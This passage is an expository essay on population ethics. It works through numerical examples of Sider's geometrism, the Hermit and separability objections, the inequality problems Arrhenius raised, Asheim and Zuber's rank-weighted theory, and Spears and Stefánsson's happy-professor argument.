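The theorem supports part of Hudson's claim, since a great many compromise theories share the average view's problem with mere addition. But it doesn't show that they all make the value of a new life depend on the ancient Egyptians, because critical-level utilitarianism is one of them and does not. The theorem also doesn't cover theories without the limit property. Some that judge a population by its worst-off member avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. Sider's theory avoids both too, and it also keeps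 the Mere Addition Principle.

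## Sider's reply: reducing each person's weight by rank

Sider called his theory geometrism. It puts everyone with a life utility of zero or more in order from the best off down, and everyone below zero in a separate order from the worst off up. The first person in each order counts in full. The theory divides the second person's life utility by a number *r*, which is greater than 1, the third person's by *r*², the fourth's by *r*³ and so on, and then adds up the results:

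value = *u*₁ + *u*₂/*r* + *u*₃/*r*² + … + *v*₁ + *v*₂/*r* + *v*₃/*r*² + …

Here the *u*s are the happy lives and the *v*s the unhappy ones. If *r* is 2, lives at 10, 6 and −4 have a value of 10 + 3 − 4, or 9. The larger *r* is, the faster the weight of each extra person falls. Sider thought the most plausible versions have *r* close to 1, but small examples are easier to follow with *r* at 2.

If *n* people are all at the same positive level *u*, their value is *u*(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*^(*n*−1)). This sum stays below *u*/(1 − 1/*r*) however large *n* is. With *r* at 1.001, a population at +1 can never be worth more than 1,001, while ten billion people at +100 are worth almost 100,100. Geometrism therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If *k* equals 1/*r*, Geometrism and Ng's Theory X' assign different values only to populations in which some people are better off than others.

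### Why a happy addition always raises the value

Suppose we add one happy person and nobody else's welfare changes.

1. Everyone at least as well off as the newcomer keeps the same place and the same weight.
2. The newcomer takes the next place. If someone held it before, that person was worse off than the newcomer, so the place now contributes more.
3. Everyone further down moves one place along. Each of their old places goes to someone at least as well off as the previous holder, so none of these places contributes less.
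4. If the newcomer is not last, the order gains a place at the end for someone at zero or above, which subtracts nothing. If the newcomer is last, the new place is the newcomer's own and adds something.
5. The unhappy people are in a separate order, so their weights stay the same.

Adding a happy person must therefore raise the value. With *r* at 2, for example, lives at 10, 6 and 4 are worth 14. If someone at 5 joins them, the person at 4 drops from third place to fourth and contributes 0.5 instead of 1, but the newcomer contributes 1.25, so the value rises to 14.75. The same reasoning in reverse shows that adding an unhappy person always lowers the value.

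Pivato (2019), in *Rank-additive population ethics*, explains this another way. On a theory like Sider's, we can count people who never exist as having zero welfare without changing the sum. Creating a happy person then has the same effect as raising someone's welfare from zero without making anyone else worse off.

Sider argued that geometrism is a compromise theory because it resembles the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. Yet it never implies that mere addition makes an outcome worse, so Hudson was wrong to claim that the hermit example refutes every compromise theory.

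Hudson could have questioned whether geometrism resembles the average view, since Sider checked this only for worlds where everyone is equally well off. With *r* at 2, a huge population at +10 is worth practically 20. If half of these people were at +2 instead, the average would drop to 6, but the value would still be practically 20. So by a stricter definition, geometrism isn't a compromise between the total and average views. This would defend Hudson's claim only by narrowing it, because extra happy people still add less and less value under geometrism.

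### Two hermits

Under geometrism, creating Hudson's hermit always increases value, but how much he adds still depends on the ancient Egyptians. In the earlier example, a hermit at +50 joins a hundred people at +60. With *r* at 1.01, he raises the value by 18.5. If a hundred ancient people at +20 had also lived, he would raise it by only 13.8, because he would push each of them down a place in the ranking. This dependence makes no practical difference when the only alternative is to create nobody, but it can when the choice is between different additions.

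Sider conceded in a note that geometrism "succumbs to a variant of the Hermit argument" with two hermits, whose relative weights depend on how well the Egyptians lived. He gave no figures. Suppose, for example, that *r* is 2 and we can create either two hermits at 7.2 or one at 10 and one at 1.

| | Hermits at 7.2 and 7.2 | Hermits at 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No Egyptians | 7.2 + 3.6 = 10.8 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 |
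| One Egyptian at 8 | 8 + 3.6 + 1.8 = 13.4 | 10 + 4 + 0.25 = 14.25 |

The equal pair is better without the Egyptian, but the unequal pair is better once we include the Egyptian, whose own life is the same whichever pair we create. The order reverses because the Egyptian outranks both hermits in the equal pair, who are at 7.2, and so halves their weights, but does not outrank the hermit at 10 in the unequal pair. An Egyptian at 12 would outrank all the hermits, and one at 0.5 would outrank none, so neither would reverse the order.

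Moving *r* closer to 1 only raises the number of Egyptians needed to reverse the ranking. With *r* at 1.01, two hermits at 5.6 are better than hermits at 10 and 1, by 11.14 to 10.99, but adding a hundred Egyptians at 8 to both outcomes is enough to reverse this.

Geometrism therefore violates separability, as the average view does. The violation is milder, because the Egyptians can never make it bad to create a happy person. But they can still determine which people we should create, which seems just as absurd as what Hudson objected to. Pivato considers violating separability a major problem for every theory that weights people by rank.

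### More for the best off

Sider did not advocate geometrism, partly because he thought it had "rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice". Arrhenius showed how extreme they are. If *r* is 2, two people at 10 are worth 15, but one at 15 and one at 2 are worth 16, even though the total has fallen from 20 to 17. In general, if two people are at the same level, raising one by *x* and lowering the other by *z* is an improvement whenever *x* is greater than *z*/*r*. Since *r* is greater than 1, *z* can be somewhat larger than *x*, so for any equal population of at least two happy people, some unequal population of the same size is better despite having a lower total.

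Bringing *r* close to 1 makes this almost harmless for two people, but not for thousands. If *r* is 1.001 and 20,000 people are at +100, raising one of them to +105 and lowering 10,000 others to +1 counts as an improvement, although it nearly halves the total. The 10,000 people at the bottom of the order have so little weight that their losses together subtract only about 4.5, while the one gain adds 5. Among unhappy people the theory tends to favor equality instead, since the most miserable person counts in full. When *r* is 2, two people at −10 are worth −15, while one at −15 and one at −2 are worth −16.

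Changing the weights would not remove the conflict with equality. Ng had already proved that the Mere Addition Principle and a modest preference for equality together lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, so a theory that keeps the principle and avoids that conclusion has to reject the preference.

A theorem in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* shows that a condition weaker than the principle is enough. For any population of happy people, it requires only that *some* outcome in which none of them is worse off, and one extra person lives at exactly zero, be at least as good as the original. Suppose a theory meets this condition and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, and its ranking never jumps when welfare changes slightly. One extra life at zero is then exactly as good as a million of them. If spreading the same total equally is never worse, we can add the million lives,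 share out the welfare, and repeat with larger numbers until everyone is barely above zero. Geometrism satisfies every assumption in this argument except the one about equality.

### More suffering

Under geometrism, unlike Theory X', adding only unhappy people never makes a world better. But each additional unhappy person makes it worse by less than the last. Arrhenius based another objection on this, imagining a crowded world where everyone lives in the same hell of illness and pain.

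Suppose *r* is 2 and ten people are at −100. Lives at −100 can never subtract more than 200 in total, and these ten subtract 199.8. Adding a million more people in the same torment therefore lowers the value by less than 0.2. If we also add one person at +1, the only happy person, that life counts in full, so the whole addition is an improvement. With *r* at 1.001, the same thing happens once about 12,000 people are in torment.

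In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) objected more generally to views on which every life worth living makes the world better, but by an amount that diminishes and has an upper limit. This description fits Sider's theory better than Hurka's or Ng's, which count some happy additions as losses. Parfit repeated his earlier point that the badness of further suffering never declines, so we can't apply such a view to bad lives. He also thought we can't plausibly restrict it to good ones.

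Pivato is more open to a restriction of this kind. He notes that a theory can use one set of weights for happy people and another for unhappy people, which would fit the common belief that the trillionth life of terrible suffering is as bad as the first. A problem arises when a population grows but its mix of lives stays the same. Suppose we keep Sider's weights for the happy, with *r* at 1.001, but count every unhappy life in full. Suppose also that in every 10,000 people, 9,999 are at +100 and one is at −100.

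| Number of people | Happy lives add | Unhappy lives subtract | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,095 | 100 | 99,995 |
| 10 million | 100,100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 20 million | 100,100 | 200,000 | −99,900 |

The happy side has nearly reached its limit in the first row, but the unhappy side keeps growing. So a world where all but one person in 10,000 flourishes becomes terrible just by getting bigger. Parfit's Absurd Conclusion arose from the same asymmetry.

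Sider's own version limits both how much happy lives can add and how much unhappy lives can subtract, but it still has a form of this problem. If the unlucky person in each 10,000 is at −101 instead, the happy lives can never add more than 100,100, but the unhappy ones can subtract up to 101,101, so the value is negative once there are more than about 46 million people. Ng's formula, which uses the average, avoids this.

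Parfit preferred the view that the value of happy lives grows without limit, but that enough excellent lives are still better than any number of much poorer ones. He accepted that numbers on a single scale could not represent this view.

### Ranking from the worst off up

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, answered the objection about inequality by reversing the ranking. They rank everyone in a single order, from worst off to best off, and multiply the weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, at each step up. Their full theory also allows a critical level and a formula that makes gains count for less at higher welfare. In the simplest version, if β is 1/2 and the worst-off person counts in full, two people at 10 have a total value of 15, while one at 2 and one at 15 have a total value of only 9.5. The total weight still has a limit, so the theory avoids the Repugnant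 Conclusion.

This theory violates the Mere Addition Principle. If one person is at +100 and another is added at +1, the newcomer ranks first, which halves the weight of the person at +100. The value falls from 100 to 51. Hudson's original argument therefore works against this theory, although it fails against geometrism. With β at 1/1.01, adding a hermit at +50 to a hundred people at +60 raises the value by about 12. If 900 ancient Egyptians had also lived at +60, adding him would lower the value by about 10.

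As Pivato observes, theories of this type also often lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. With β at 1/2 and one person at +100, adding someone at −1 gives a value of 49, while adding two people at +1 instead gives 26.5. Asheim and Zuber do avoid the more extreme result that Arrhenius called the Very Sadistic Conclusion, in which for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse.

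Asheim and Zuber also prove that if we keep copying two populations, the comparison between them comes to depend on the worst off alone. This priority for the worst off can be as extreme as geometrism's priority for the best off. With β at 1/1.001 and 20,000 people at +100, raising 10,000 of them to +199 would not make up for lowering one person to +95. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, criticises the theory for this, arguing that it protects small minorities too much and neglects the interests of the whole.

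### Adding a happy professor

Ng's theory and Asheim and Zuber's both count some additions of happy people as losses, and how many depends on how quickly the weight given to extra people declines. Spears and Stefánsson used the case of the happy professor to work out how slow that decline has to be. They set Sider's theory aside because it never counts adding a happy person as a loss, and because of its results about inequality.

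Their 2024 calculations combine about 120 billion past people with a vast future population whose lives are much better than a happy professor's today. They think such a future is probable, but their argument requires only that the professor would not make the world worse if that future came about.

On Ng's theory the professor lowers the average, and on Asheim and Zuber's the professor reduces the weight of everyone better off. One extra person can make up for this in such a huge population only if weights decline very slowly. The limit in Ng's formula, 1/(1 − *k*), must be at least about 2.35 trillion, and β at least 0.999999999999777.

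With these figures, Spears and Stefánsson compared ten billion very well-off people with a crowd who each have 1 per cent as much welfare. On the total view, the crowd is better once it has more than 1 trillion members. On Ng's theory it needs 1.30 trillion, and on Asheim and Zuber's 1.13 trillion. The results are close because ten billion is less than half a per cent of 2.35 trillion, and at that size extra people still count almost in full. Both theories avoid the general Repugnant Conclusion. If the ten billion are at +100, they are better than any crowd at +0.42 on Ng's theory and any crowd at +0.22 on Asheim and Zuber's. But someone who rejected the total view because it ranks huge crowds with poor lives above smaller, well-off populations gains very little from either theory.

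A 2021 draft by Spears and Stefánsson extends the argument to any theory that multiplies average welfare by a curve that rises with population but never gets steeper. Suppose that ten trillion people will live, with an average welfare a hundred times the newcomer's. For the newcomer not to make things worse, the curve at ten trillion must be almost as steep as a straight line from zero to that point. Because the curve never gets steeper, it must have been at least that steep all the way up, so its height at ten billion is at most about 1.1 per cent of its height at ten trillion. Ten trillion people at +1 are therefore better than ten billion at +90, whatever the curve's exact shape.

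The professor places no restriction on geometrism, but *r* can be no more than about 1.000000000007 if the hundred-billionth person in the order is to count at least half as much as the first. With *r* that small, a large enough crowd at +1 ranks above any group of fewer than about 1.4 billion people at +100.

Supporters of the other two theories could accept that the professor makes a splendid world worse. Spears and Stefánsson mention another option, limiting how much any one person's welfare can contribute. People in the splendid future would then count for little more than the professor, however much better their lives were, and weights could decline faster. Asheim and Zuber already rely on such a limit to show that there is some amount of misery that is never better to add than happy people. But with this limit, even an enormous gain for someone already very well off may add almost nothing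 to the world's value.
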